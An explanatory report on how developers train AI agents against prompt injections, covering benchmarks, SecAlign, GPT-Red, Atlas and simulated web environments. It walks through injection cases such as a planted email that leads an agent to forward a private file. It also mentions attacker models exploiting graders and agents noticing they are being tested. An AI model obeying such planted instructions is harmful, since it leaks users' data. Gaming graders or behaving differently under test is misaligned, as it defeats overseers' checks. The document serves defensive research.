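# Training AI agents by reinforcement learning in environments that contain prompt injections

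## Injections in tool content and why developers train against them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes an instruction into material the model will read, hoping the model will act on it. The term dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker has no contact with the model and leaves the instruction where the model is likely to fetch it, such as in a web page or an email.

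The indirect form became more serious as developers turned language models into agents. An agent works through a task in steps, calling tools (a search engine, a mailbox, a file store) and reading what they return. An instruction planted in that content, called an injection, can divert the agent from what its user asked for. Developers have responded by adding safeguards outside the model and by training the model itself. Since 2025 that training has included reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, exposes them during training to injections in simulated web content and rewards them for not complying. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of programme at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

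### How an agent reads its email

When a user asks an agent to summarize unread email, the application around the model first assembles a text. The text opens with a system prompt, in which the developer states the agent's job and lists its tools, each with a tool description that explains what the tool does and how to call it. The user's request comes next. The model reads this text and writes its first action, a call to the tool that lists unread messages. The application runs the call and appends the result, called the tool response, to the text. The model then reads the whole text again, including the emails, and writes another action, such as opening an attachment. When it writes a reply with no tool call, the loop ends and the user gets the summary. One complete attempt, from request to final reply, is called a rollout.

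*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that draws its action at step t from π(aₜ | s, u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where π is the model, s is the system prompt, u is the user's task, and each earlier a and o is an action and the content it returned. The developer controls s and the user controls u, but third parties can write into the o's, and that text remains in the model's input at every later step.

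Suppose one of the unread emails asks the agent to forward a file from the user's documents to an outside address. The agent has tools for reading files and sending mail because legitimate tasks need both. If it tries to forward the file, the application does so with the user's permissions, and the user may see only a good summary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent answering overnight email ends up sharing the user's bank statements. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that in one of OpenAI's internal demonstrations, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply.

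### One channel for orders and information

Models can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction from their user. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this weakness to an old design fault, sending commands and data through the same channel. Early telephone networks signalled the end of a call with a tone on the voice line, so a caller who could whistle that tone could get free calls. Databases had the same problem when applications pasted a visitor's input into the text of a command. In both cases, engineers fixed the problem by separating commands from data, so that no data could pass for a command.

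Chen and colleagues propose the same fix for language models. Applications now label the parts of the text by role (system, user, tool), and the software that assembles the text can stop an email from closing its own section and opening a false one. But the labels are part of the text, and the model has to learn what they mean. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this makes the comparison with databases dangerous. A database engine is built to treat instructions and data differently, but for a language model, he writes, there is "only ever 'next token'" (a token is the small unit of text that the model predicts). Training adds the distinction to a technology that lacks it, so prompt injection may never be eliminated in the way that properly built database queries eliminate SQL injection.

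The evidence so far supports him. Nobody has shown a trained model that treats the boundary as absolute, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". Training can make the wrong action less likely, which is useful, but developers still need safeguards that limit what a deceived agent can do.

### Why refusal is not enough

Developers had years of practice training models to resist jailbreaks, but little of that practice carries over to injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and asks for something the developer has forbidden, so the model can decline. In an injection, the attacker is a third party, the user is innocent, and the planted request need not look harmful. Users ask agents to forward files every day, for example, and an injected request to forward one is wrong only because of who made it. For this reason, Chen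 and colleagues hold that general safety training and jailbreak filters cannot catch such requests.

Content with an injection in it also tends to contain information the task needs. The email with the planted request may announce a changed meeting time, which a good summary would include. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence protects the file but leaves the user's task unfinished, and anyone able to send an email could stop it from working.

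The agent also has to act on some of what third parties write in tool responses. One test task asks it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment accordingly. The agent must take the new amount from the notice but disregard any other request that someone has inserted into the same file, and a list of forbidden phrases cannot make that distinction.

### Three measures and a small count

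An agent can fail in two ways, so one measure is not enough. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced three measures and a set of simulated workplaces that much later research has reused. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) illustrates AgentDojo's user tasks with a request to summarise unread email and forward it to a team lead, which is much like the running example. Programs then check the simulated mailbox for what the agent sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

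Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no injection is present. Utility under attack is the share it completes when an injection is present. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of scenarios, in which the agent carries out the injected instruction.

Suppose a tester builds 20 inboxes and runs the agent on each of them twice, once clean and once with the planted email. On the clean inboxes it writes a correct summary 18 times, so benign utility is 90%. On the poisoned ones the runs end as follows:

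| What the agent does | Inboxes |
|---|---|
| Writes the summary, leaves the file alone | 12 |
| Writes the summary and forwards the file | 2 |
| Forwards the file, never finishes the summary | 1 |
| Breaks off and does neither | 5 |

The agent forwarded the file in 3 inboxes of 20, an ASR of 15%. It finished the summary in 14, which makes utility under attack 70%. That is how He and colleagues count; Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the attack had no side effects, and on their definition the figure is 12 of 20, or 60%. (With one attack per inbox, the share of attacks and the share of scenarios are the same. They separate once the attacker may try again.)

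ASR can mislead because the five abandoned inboxes count in the agent's favour, and an agent that never opened a message would score a perfect 0%. Incompetence can also lower ASR. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 were easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after trying to follow the injected instructions. High utility under attack can mislead too. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning that can earn extra reward when the user's task still succeeds. With that reward, utility under attack matched or exceeded the benign level, so a hijacked agent's work could look normal.

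### Training on fixed examples

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each next token is. The simplest way to train against injections is supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model an input with the right answer and shifts the weights to make that answer more probable. For StruQ, Chen and colleagues started with a standard collection of instructions, data and answers. They added a stray instruction to some of the data and kept the answer to the original instruction as the target. After this training, the success rate of every hand-written attack they tried fell below 2%. An attack that uses the model's gradients to search for effective strings still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%.

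Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, thought they knew why so much was left. StruQ's training raises the probability of the good answer and is silent about the bad one. With the astronomical number of replies that a language model could give, making one of them likelier does little to push down another. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. For each poisoned input x there is a preferred answer y⁺, which responds to the user, and a rejected answer y⁻, which responds to the injection. The training minimises

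−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy of it from before, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, with both measured against the frozen copy. This is preference training. On two models for which StruQ left success rates of 27% and 45% against the strongest optimised attacks, SecAlign brought them to 1% and 8%.

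Those tests were much simpler than an agent's tasks, however. Each consisted of one instruction, one piece of data and one reply, and the attack succeeded if the reply began with a particular word. SecAlign had also always placed the injection at the end of the data. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, tested the method on agents and found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model then gave no answer. Training cut its benign utility from 59.8% to 15.5%, and attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios. Putting about half of the training injections at the start of the data raised benign utility to 84.5%, with attacks succeeding in only 1.9% of scenarios.

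So preference training on generic text can also produce a usable agent, and reinforcement learning is not the only option. But the resulting agent can still be vulnerable to injections. The attacker model in *Learning to Inject* reached a success rate of 21.88% against the released 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, on which template attacks failed outright. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking fine-tuning defences with attacks designed around the model's architecture.

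### Practising whole tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score outcomes, but no example of a correct answer. In the running example, the developer sets up a simulated mailbox containing the planted email and lets the agent attempt the summary, say, eight times. In five rollouts, the agent writes a correct summary and leaves the file where it is. In two it forwards the file, and in one it gives up. A grader gives the first five a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the actions in the higher-scoring rollouts more likely and those in the others less likely. Common versions score each rollout relative to the others on the same task. The updated agent then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats over many tasks.

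Reinforcement learning adds feedback on the agent's own behaviour over a whole task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the agent on recorded examples and gives no guidance once it departs from them, for instance by skipping a tool call because an email has a commanding tone. In reinforcement learning, an agent that makes this mistake during training fails the task and receives no reward.

He and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning on two small open models. They gathered injections with two automated attackers and trained each model on each collection twice, once to imitate the original model's actions on clean inputs and once by reinforcement learning. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of clean AgentDojo tasks. It completed 49.5% or 53.6% after imitation, depending on the collection, and 54.6% or 60.8% after reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.2% to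 about 16% with imitation and to between 26% and 30% with reinforcement learning.

But the imitation-trained model had the lower ASR in all four comparisons under the most damaging of three unfamiliar attacks. On one collection, the attack succeeded against Qwen3-4B in 15.0% of scenarios after imitation and 27.5% after reinforcement learning. That is a difference of only 6 against 11 scenarios out of 40, and part of it could arise because agents that abandon more of their work give an attacker fewer openings. Still, reinforcement learning's advantage in this experiment was that the agent could do more ordinary work, and the results don't support the idea that reinforcement learning by itself makes an agent harder to hijack.

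How well an agent learns to resist injections depends largely on which attacks it sees in training. Wallace and colleagues warn that models rewarded for resisting a limited set of injections quickly overfit to its patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

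## What developers say they have done

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published accounts of training their models against prompt injections, ranging from a single paragraph to a full technical paper. To judge such an account, an outsider needs to know where the training attacks came from and what the agent was rewarded for. A comparison between the finished model and a copy trained the same way but without the injections would be even more useful, but none of these accounts includes one for a model that the developer released.

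### Gemini and supervised fine-tuning

The earliest of the three accounts is *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025 as its strategy for protecting agents built on its Gemini models. The test scenario is similar to the running example. An agent can read and send email for a user, who mentioned something private earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number, and now asks for a summary of the latest message. The attacker controls the text of that message and wants the agent to send the private detail to an outside address.

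Google DeepMind used four attack methods to write these messages automatically. In Actor Critic, an attacker model proposes an injection, receives a score for how probable the unwanted action has become, and tries again. Beam Search starts with a plain request for the information and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that make the action more probable. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which other researchers designed for jailbreaks, also uses an attacker model, but that model sees only the text of the agent's replies. This is closer to a real attack, since attackers can rarely read a commercial model's probabilities. Google DeepMind runs its attacks continuously against old and new versions of Gemini, so that each version is tested with injections fitted to its weaknesses.

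Google DeepMind also used the automated attacks to make training data. It generated simulated user requests, ran the attacks to find injections that worked on them, and paired each poisoned input with a response that does what the user asked and ignores the injection. It then trained Gemini on these pairs by supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Piet and colleagues did much the same for StruQ, though their attacks came from a different source. Google DeepMind mentions reinforcement learning too, but only in one sentence, without explaining what the model practised on or what it was rewarded for.

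In a fixed set of attacks, 92% succeeded against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5, which had received the training. An attacker who can revise injections that fail should do better than 18%. Google DeepMind had found that several other defences held up against fixed attacks but did much worse once the attacks adapted to them. Its automated attacks still found working injections against Gemini 2.5.

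The comparison also mixes the effect of the training with everything else that changed between the two versions. Gemini 2.5 is more capable, which could raise or lower the success rate. A more capable model may be quicker to notice a suspicious request, but it may also be better at carrying out the attacker's task, as Debenedetti and colleagues suspected of the 2024 models. The training probably accounts for much of the drop, since 74 percentage points is hard to attribute to general progress alone. But nobody outside Google can say how much without a version of Gemini 2.5 that wasn't trained on the injection examples.

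Google DeepMind recommends combining the training with other defences. It tested the trained model with one called Warning, which adds to the model's input a caution about instructions in retrieved content. The company has kept to this view. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's GenAI Security Team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that injection isn't a problem one solves and then leaves behind.

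### Microsoft's defences outside the model

Microsoft (2025) published an account of its own defences two months after the Gemini paper, and they do not include training the main model. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, and it prefers deterministic defences where possible. Training a model to ignore injections would count as probabilistic.

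Spotlighting, one of Microsoft's probabilistic defences, changes outside text before the model reads it, to help the model distinguish that text from the user's words. The application can put random markers before and after the text, insert a special character throughout it, or convert all of it into an encoding that the model can read. In each case the system prompt contains an explanation of the change and an instruction not to obey commands in the marked text. The defence still depends on the model following that instruction. Microsoft has also trained a separate classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injections in several languages, and the documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot describes classifiers that detect and block injections.

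Microsoft designed its deterministic defences on the assumption that some injections will get through. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injected Copilot could leak data through the address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route and several similar ones. Companies can restrict which files Copilot may use. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. In the running example, this approval step would stop the file from being forwarded even if the agent followed the instructions in the planted email, provided that the user checked the draft before approving it.

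A company can put all these defences around a model that somebody else trained, whereas training against injections requires changing the model itself. Microsoft also ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 participants attacked a set of defences, and it released the resulting prompts, over 370,000 in all, which others could use for training. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) describes how researchers at Meta and the University of Maryland used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model.

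### Anthropic's paragraph on reward

Anthropic said it uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to resist prompt injections in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5 and opened its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, to more subscribers. During training, the model encounters injections in simulated web content and receives a reward when it correctly identifies them and refuses to comply, even if they sound authoritative or urgent.

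Anthropic discloses little else about the training. It doesn't say who or what wrote the injections, how many there were, or how much of the model's training they took up. It also doesn't say whether the model had to finish the user's task to earn the reward. This last omission matters most for ordinary users, because an agent that reported the planted email and stopped would still have earned the reward Anthropic describes. Anthropic may well have rewarded finished work too, since Claude has to be useful in a browser.

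Anthropic probably began this training before Opus 4.5. Wallace and colleagues cite the system card of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for an example of reinforcement learning that rewards models for resisting malicious inputs. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks.) They say such inputs usually come from human testers, prompted language models and real attacks on products, but they don't say which of these Anthropic used.

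Anthropic published attack success rates for four Claude models with its account. It tested each model without safeguards, with the browser extension's original safeguards, and with improved ones, so readers can see how the safeguards change each model's rate. The effect of the training is harder to see because the only available comparison is between Opus 4.5 and other Claude models, which differ in size and age as well as in whatever injection training they received.

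Besides the training, Anthropic credits better classifiers and a team of human testers who continuously probe the browser agent. It says human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI was already investing heavily in an automated system, and it later reported the opposite result on one set of scenarios.

### The Atlas loop

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's browser. In its agent mode, the model views pages, clicks and types as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes how the company searches for attacks on this agent and retrains it. A security update to Atlas prompted the publication. OpenAI had made the update after its own testing found a new class of injections.

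OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that searches for prompt injections, so that it learns from both successful and failed attacks. Before settling on an injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as though it had encountered that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection and rerun the simulation as needed, within its limits, before submitting a final version.

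The record of the agent's reasoning and actions gives the attacker much more information than a verdict of success or failure. If the agent opened the planted email but rejected the request after concluding that it hadn't come from the user, the record shows that the attacker's text reached the agent and where the agent's reasoning turned against it. If the agent never opened the email, the wording may not have been the problem. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning to outsiders, and it hopes that this advantage will let its attacker find weaknesses before anyone else does.

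OpenAI gives several reasons for training the attacker by reinforcement learning. Harms such as an unauthorised bank transfer may come only after many steps, and reinforcement learning can work with a success signal that is delayed and rare. The attacker is a frontier model, so it should improve as OpenAI's models do. Repeated attempts with feedback also resemble the behaviour of a persistent human attacker. OpenAI writes that most earlier automated testing found simple failures, such as a model outputting a particular string or making one wrong tool call. It says its attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that did not appear in OpenAI's human testing campaign or in outside reports.

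This attacker found the exploit that made the agent send the resignation letter instead of an out-of-office reply, and OpenAI then used the exploit to strengthen Atlas. Someone who asks for an out-of-office reply has no reason to expect danger. The attack had little to do with that request, since the instruction could have taken effect during any task that led the agent to open the email.

When the attacker finds a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI had released one such version to all Atlas users by the time of the announcement. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. If OpenAI sees real attackers using a new technique, it can add that technique to the same process.

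By the end of 2025, OpenAI had described a complete cycle, from finding an attack to shipping a retrained agent. It said it trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, but said only that it trained the agent "adversarially", which could mean supervised fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning, or both. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update. Those rates would not have isolated the effect of the training anyway, because the update also added new safeguards.

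### What GPT-Red added

Seven months later, Wallace and colleagues supplied much of the missing information. OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, by self-play, with the attacker and defenders learning at the same time. After that training ended, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate injections for the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, which it was about to release. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders that GPT-Red had trained against.

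OpenAI built the training tasks from its existing agent tasks, letting the attacker edit one piece of what the agent reads. Wallace and colleagues say the agent should ignore the malicious instruction and solve its original task. Anthropic's account is unclear about what the agent should do.

OpenAI used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in the reinforcement learning of its production models. Wallace and colleagues write that this began "as early as GPT-5.2", but OpenAI's announcement of their work puts the start at GPT-5.3. The discrepancy affects which model can serve as the baseline in a before-and-after comparison. It is also unclear whether the Atlas attacker was one of these earlier versions, though it used a similar method, with repeated trials against a simulated agent, and the dates would fit.

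Wallace and colleagues report that training GPT-Red, the attacker, took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models in the GPT-5 series. They call it the largest published run of its kind for safety. For GPT-5.6, they write only that training included "a set" of GPT-Red's attacks. They don't say what share of that model's training the injections made up, or how the result would change if OpenAI used half as many.

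There is no version of GPT-5.6 trained without prompt injections. OpenAI compares it with earlier releases. In its automated exercise on indirect injections, the earliest is GPT-5.3, which had already been trained on attacks from an earlier system. For direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, the earliest is GPT-5.1, which had some robustness training but none against strong automated attackers. The paper's controlled experiments test direct attacks on smaller models. They provide evidence about whether the method works, but they can't show how it affected the released agent.

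OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities did not suffer, but its announcement includes no figures to support this. The company has not released GPT-Red, reasonably arguing that a model trained to attack agents would be valuable to criminals. Outsiders therefore can't use GPT-Red to check OpenAI's results or to test other companies' agents.

### Disclosure in system cards

Developers also report on injections in the system cards they publish with new models, mainly by describing tests. VentureBeat compared several cards and found that Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of agent use. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but didn't break them down by kind of use or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant than earlier models and gave relative improvements without the underlying rates. In a later comparison, VentureBeat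 reported that the card for GPT-5.5 covered only one kind of use, connections to outside services, and only attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

A company with a fuller card did not necessarily train its model more, or better. Anthropic, for example, has measured attacks carefully but said little about its training. OpenAI published the most about its training in a separate paper, and then updated the GPT-5.6 card in August 2026 with results against GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that these results were much better for direct attacks than for indirect ones.

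Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", noticed a short section on the subject in the original GPT-5.6 card. Willison (2026) thinks the labs' training does appear to make these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts can't rule out that a more sophisticated attacker would succeed. The developers' accounts all point towards improvement too, but they omit a good deal, mostly about the agent's own training.

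| | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 (May 2025) | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | OpenAI: Atlas agent (December 2025) | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of attacks | Automated attack methods | Undisclosed | Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning | GPT-Red, an attacker model trained by self-play |
| Type of environment | Simulated user requests with injections in retrieved content | Simulated web content | Simulated browser tasks for the attacker; the agent's training tasks undisclosed | Existing agent tasks with an insertion point: browsing, connected services and function calls, with coding held out for testing |
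| Reward | Mainly supervised, so no reward; undisclosed for the reinforcement learning | Identifying the injection and refusing to comply; credit for finishing the task undisclosed | Undisclosed, as is the training method | Ignoring the injection and completing the user's task |
| Amount of training | No figure in the main text | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | For the attacker, about the same computing power as the reinforcement learning of recent GPT-5 models; for the agent, undisclosed |
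| Comparison with an untrained version | None; Gemini 2.0 instead | None; other Claude models instead | None | None; earlier GPT models instead, plus experiments on smaller models |
| Data or code released | None announced | None announced | None announced; one demonstration | Sample attacks only; GPT-Red stays internal |

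## Building the training tasks and placing the injections

Wallace and colleagues made most of OpenAI's injection tasks by converting tasks already used to train agents in ordinary skills, such as searching the web or reading a calendar. Each converted task is a seeded environment, meaning a simulated task with tools, a grader and an injection somewhere in what the agent will read. The agent therefore encounters injections in the same kinds of work it is learning to do, and OpenAI can convert new tasks as it adds them.

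### Converting an ordinary task

OpenAI's conversion procedure starts with a conversation, a set of files and a defender, the model under attack. It picks an insertion point, where the attacker may write, and gives the attacker a goal that suits the task and its tools. In a task with web access, the goal may be to send a secret key to an outside address. In a coding task, it may be to delete a directory or run untrusted code.

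The attacker model usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point. It writes an injection and can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times before submitting a final version. OpenAI discards the trial runs, checks the submission and inserts it. The defender then resumes work from that point. Separate checks then determine whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.

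Resuming from the insertion point guarantees that the defender reads the injection. If it had to reach the poisoned page on its own, many rollouts would miss the page and would not test the defender's resistance. However, starting there gives the defender little practice at avoiding suspicious pages.

An attacker model that learns from reward may also learn attacks that no real attacker could carry out. A criminal might control part of a web page, for example, but not the search tool that returns it. Wallace and colleagues therefore limit the attacker to one tool response or a set of unprivileged files. It can't edit AGENTS.md, the file where users leave standing instructions for a coding agent. Programs and language models check whether each attack stays within these limits, and sometimes also check its length or whether it matches the tool's normal output format. An invalid attack gets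 no reward.

OpenAI gives its attacker more information. The attacker sometimes sees everything the defender did after reading a draft injection, and it often sees the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens. Outsiders rarely have this access, so GPT-Red's injections are probably better fitted to the defender than most real ones, though they can appear in fewer places.

### An email task from start to finish

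Suppose a developer turns the running example, in which a user asks for a summary of unread email, into a training task. The names below are invented, but the parts correspond to those in OpenAI's environments.

| Part | In this task |
|---|---|
| Tools | `list_unread`, `read_email`, `read_file`, `send_email` |
| Mailbox | `inbox.json`, with six unread messages |
| Private file | `documents/tax_return.pdf` |
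| Insertion point | The body of message 4, which announces a new meeting time |
| Attacker's goal | Get the tax return sent to an outside address |
| Validity check | `check_edit` compares the mailbox before and after the attacker's edit |
| Attack grader | `check_outbox` looks for the tax return in outgoing mail |
| Task grader | `check_summary` looks for the main point of each message |

The agent calls `list_unread`, gets six subject lines and opens the first three messages. When it calls `read_email` for the fourth, the environment holds back the response and sends the attacker model the original message, the user's request and the attack goal. The attacker adds a paragraph that presents forwarding the file as an office procedure. `check_edit` confirms that the sender, the subject and the other five messages are unchanged, and that the new meeting time is still included. The environment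 then returns the edited message, and the agent continues.

In one rollout, the agent reads the remaining messages and writes a summary that includes the new meeting time. `check_outbox` finds no outgoing mail and `check_summary` passes. In a second rollout, the agent calls `read_file` and `send_email` before writing an equally good summary, so only `check_outbox` detects the attack. In a third, the agent notices the injection and leaves all of message 4 out of the summary. The tax return is safe, but `check_summary` fails because the user doesn't learn that the meeting has moved.

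The graders have to be precise because the attacker model will exploit any mistake in them. If `check_outbox` counted every outgoing email as a successful attack, the attacker could succeed by prompting the agent to send a harmless acknowledgement. Wallace and colleagues found attackers exploiting graders in a similar way in tasks with direct injections. One set of instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. A defender trained on these grades could learn to avoid good behaviour.

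### Where GPT-Red's attacker can write

OpenAI used the same method in several kinds of agent work. In browsing tasks, which range from quick searches to long research, the attacker edits the text of one website before the defender reads it. Connector tasks use services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, and the attacker edits an email body or event description. In function-calling tasks, the defender has tools like those an outside developer might supply, and the attacker replaces one tool output that could plausibly contain third-party text. In coding tasks, which OpenAI reserved for testing GPT-5.6, the attacker edits selected local files or a tool response.

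Some tasks use images. When the defender operates a computer through screenshots, the attacker can change one region of a web page that OpenAI has marked beforehand, such as a banner advertisement or a comment block. When the defender retrieves documents or search results, the attacker can add an image or replace an existing one. A replacement must preserve the facts needed for the user's task, so a scanned financial page might show the correct figures and a malicious note. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images than on text.

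### Tools that run

In tasks like these, as in AgentDojo, software carries out the agent's calls, so a program can check what the agent did without relying on the agent's account of it.

Somebody has to write that software, however, and it has to handle whatever the agent tries. OpenAI already had the tasks, so converting them probably cost little compared with training GPT-Red, though Wallace and colleagues give no figure. A university group starting from nothing would have to build every mailbox, shop and calendar itself. It would likely end up with a small set of tasks, whose peculiarities an agent can learn.

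### Chrome's synthetic web

Google has automated much of this building work. Its *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a private imitation of the web for auto browse, the Chrome feature in which an agent visits sites and fills in forms for a user. The imitation contains thousands of simulated websites, including shops, service marketplaces, social media feeds and recipe sites. Each run starts from the same clean state, and the agent cannot reach any real site.

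A person describes what a user would do on a website, and a group of agents builds the site. A research agent writes the specification, which for a shop might include product filters, coupon codes and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then open the site in Chrome, click through it, study screenshots and report faults. The builder's repairs sometimes cause new faults, so the critics check again.

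Much of the engineering is there to prevent the agent from noticing that it is in a test, a problem Google calls eval awareness. A model that suspects a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. The agent goes to an ordinary address, such as YouTube's, because putting all the sites under one test address would reveal the test. The sandbox around the browser intercepts the connection and sends it to a local program, which returns the imitation site.

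Chrome would normally treat this as an attack and show a warning. The local program therefore issues a certificate for each site, and Google configures the sandboxed browser in advance to trust those certificates. The sites also have to work properly, since agents often notice when pages seem static or unfinished.

Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome's AI agents* (2026) reports that engineers first selected an attack by adding a parameter to the page's address, but models often noticed the odd address and realised they were in a test. The engineers now send the attack's identifier in a request header, which doesn't appear in the address, and the server adds the malicious content to the page.

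The same flaw would do more harm in training. If every poisoned page had an odd address, an agent could earn its reward by being cautious at odd addresses. It would look resistant in the simulator but might have learned nothing about injections on real pages.

Google can put an injection at any step of a task, in visible text, an image or the labels that screen readers use. It also lists WebMCP, an interface through which websites offer tools to agents, as a place where attackers can hide instructions. According to Mediasat, Google's system produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, over 30 times as many as an engineer could produce by hand.

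Google presents the mirror dimension as a place for evaluation and mentions training only in general terms, as when it explains why training and testing agents on the live web is a bad idea. Infobae's *Qué es la “dimensión espejo” de Google* (2026) reports that Google created it for both training and testing, but neither Google nor Infobae describes a reward or a model trained on these sites. The environment could support reinforcement learning, since it resets cleanly and runs many tasks, but the evidence shows only that Google uses it for testing.

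Live Hindustan, a Hindi-language news site, notes that Google also did not disclose how often its agent passed or failed those tests. The mirror dimension is more realistic than a mock email service in that the agent uses a real browser on working pages. Google hasn't published the cost, which includes running several agents to build each site.

### Pages that a model predicts

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) replaces working websites during training with a web world model, a language model that predicts the page that follows an action. The agent receives each page as a text outline of its fields, buttons and contents. When it clicks a button, the world model, WebWorld-14B, writes the next outline. A task therefore needs only a goal and a first page.

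The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Hashmi and colleagues kept the world model and the judge fixed throughout.

They tested the agent on 150 form-filling tasks. In each one, the first page contains the records and rules that determine the answer. The agent uses them to work out, for example, the priority of a return or the cheapest product that meets several conditions. It must then fill in the form and submit it within 12 actions, without changing two protected fields or pressing "Save draft" or "Reset all". Fifty of the tasks are close variants of eight others, which limits the set's variety.

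Training had two stages. In the first, which contained no injections, a curriculum model wrote new tasks and received the highest reward for tasks that the agent solved about half the time. The algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task that the agent always solves or always fails. In one recorded update, 178 of 300 groups of attempts were useless because every attempt in the group received the same reward.

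The second stage added an attacker model. The attacker chose an instruction and a step, and the world model wrote the next page with that instruction on it. Hashmi and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for a success flip, an injection that turned a successful attempt into a failure. To measure this, they saved several clean attempts at each task, replayed each one up to the chosen step, added the injection and let the agent continue. Leaving out a penalty for repetitive attacks, the reward was

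R = Σ cᵢbᵢvᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the judge accepted clean attempt i, vᵢ is 1 if the injection appeared on the page, and bᵢ is 1 if the agent then failed. Suppose the judge accepted four of six clean attempts, and three of those four failed once the injection appeared. The attacker would earn 3/4. The two attempts that had failed anyway don't count, so the attacker can't profit from tasks that are simply too hard for the agent.

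A success flip does not prove that the agent obeyed the injection. When the world model rewrites the page, it may remove a button that the task needs, and Hashmi and colleagues did not check that tasks remained possible. OpenAI guards against this problem by requiring replacement images to preserve the necessary facts. A flip can also happen by chance. In the evaluation, 29.1% of paired attempts succeeded without an attack and failed with one, but 5.5% did the reverse, which suggests how much the outcome varies from run to run.

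Hashmi and colleagues then trained the agent on a planned mixture of half new attacks, a quarter earlier attacks and a quarter clean tasks. The clean tasks give it practice at ordinary work, and the earlier attacks should keep it from forgetting how to handle them.

### What AdvSim2Real found

The figures below are percentages of tasks completed. A program checked the forms in the real browser, and the language-model judge graded the simulated tasks.

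| Agent | Simulated, no injection | Simulated, attackers from training | Simulated, unseen attacker | Real browser, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89 | 48.07 | 23.00 | 25.56 |
| After the first stage | 79.33 | 54.34 | Not run | 44.44 |
| After both stages | 81.33 | 57.48 | 30.72 | Not run |

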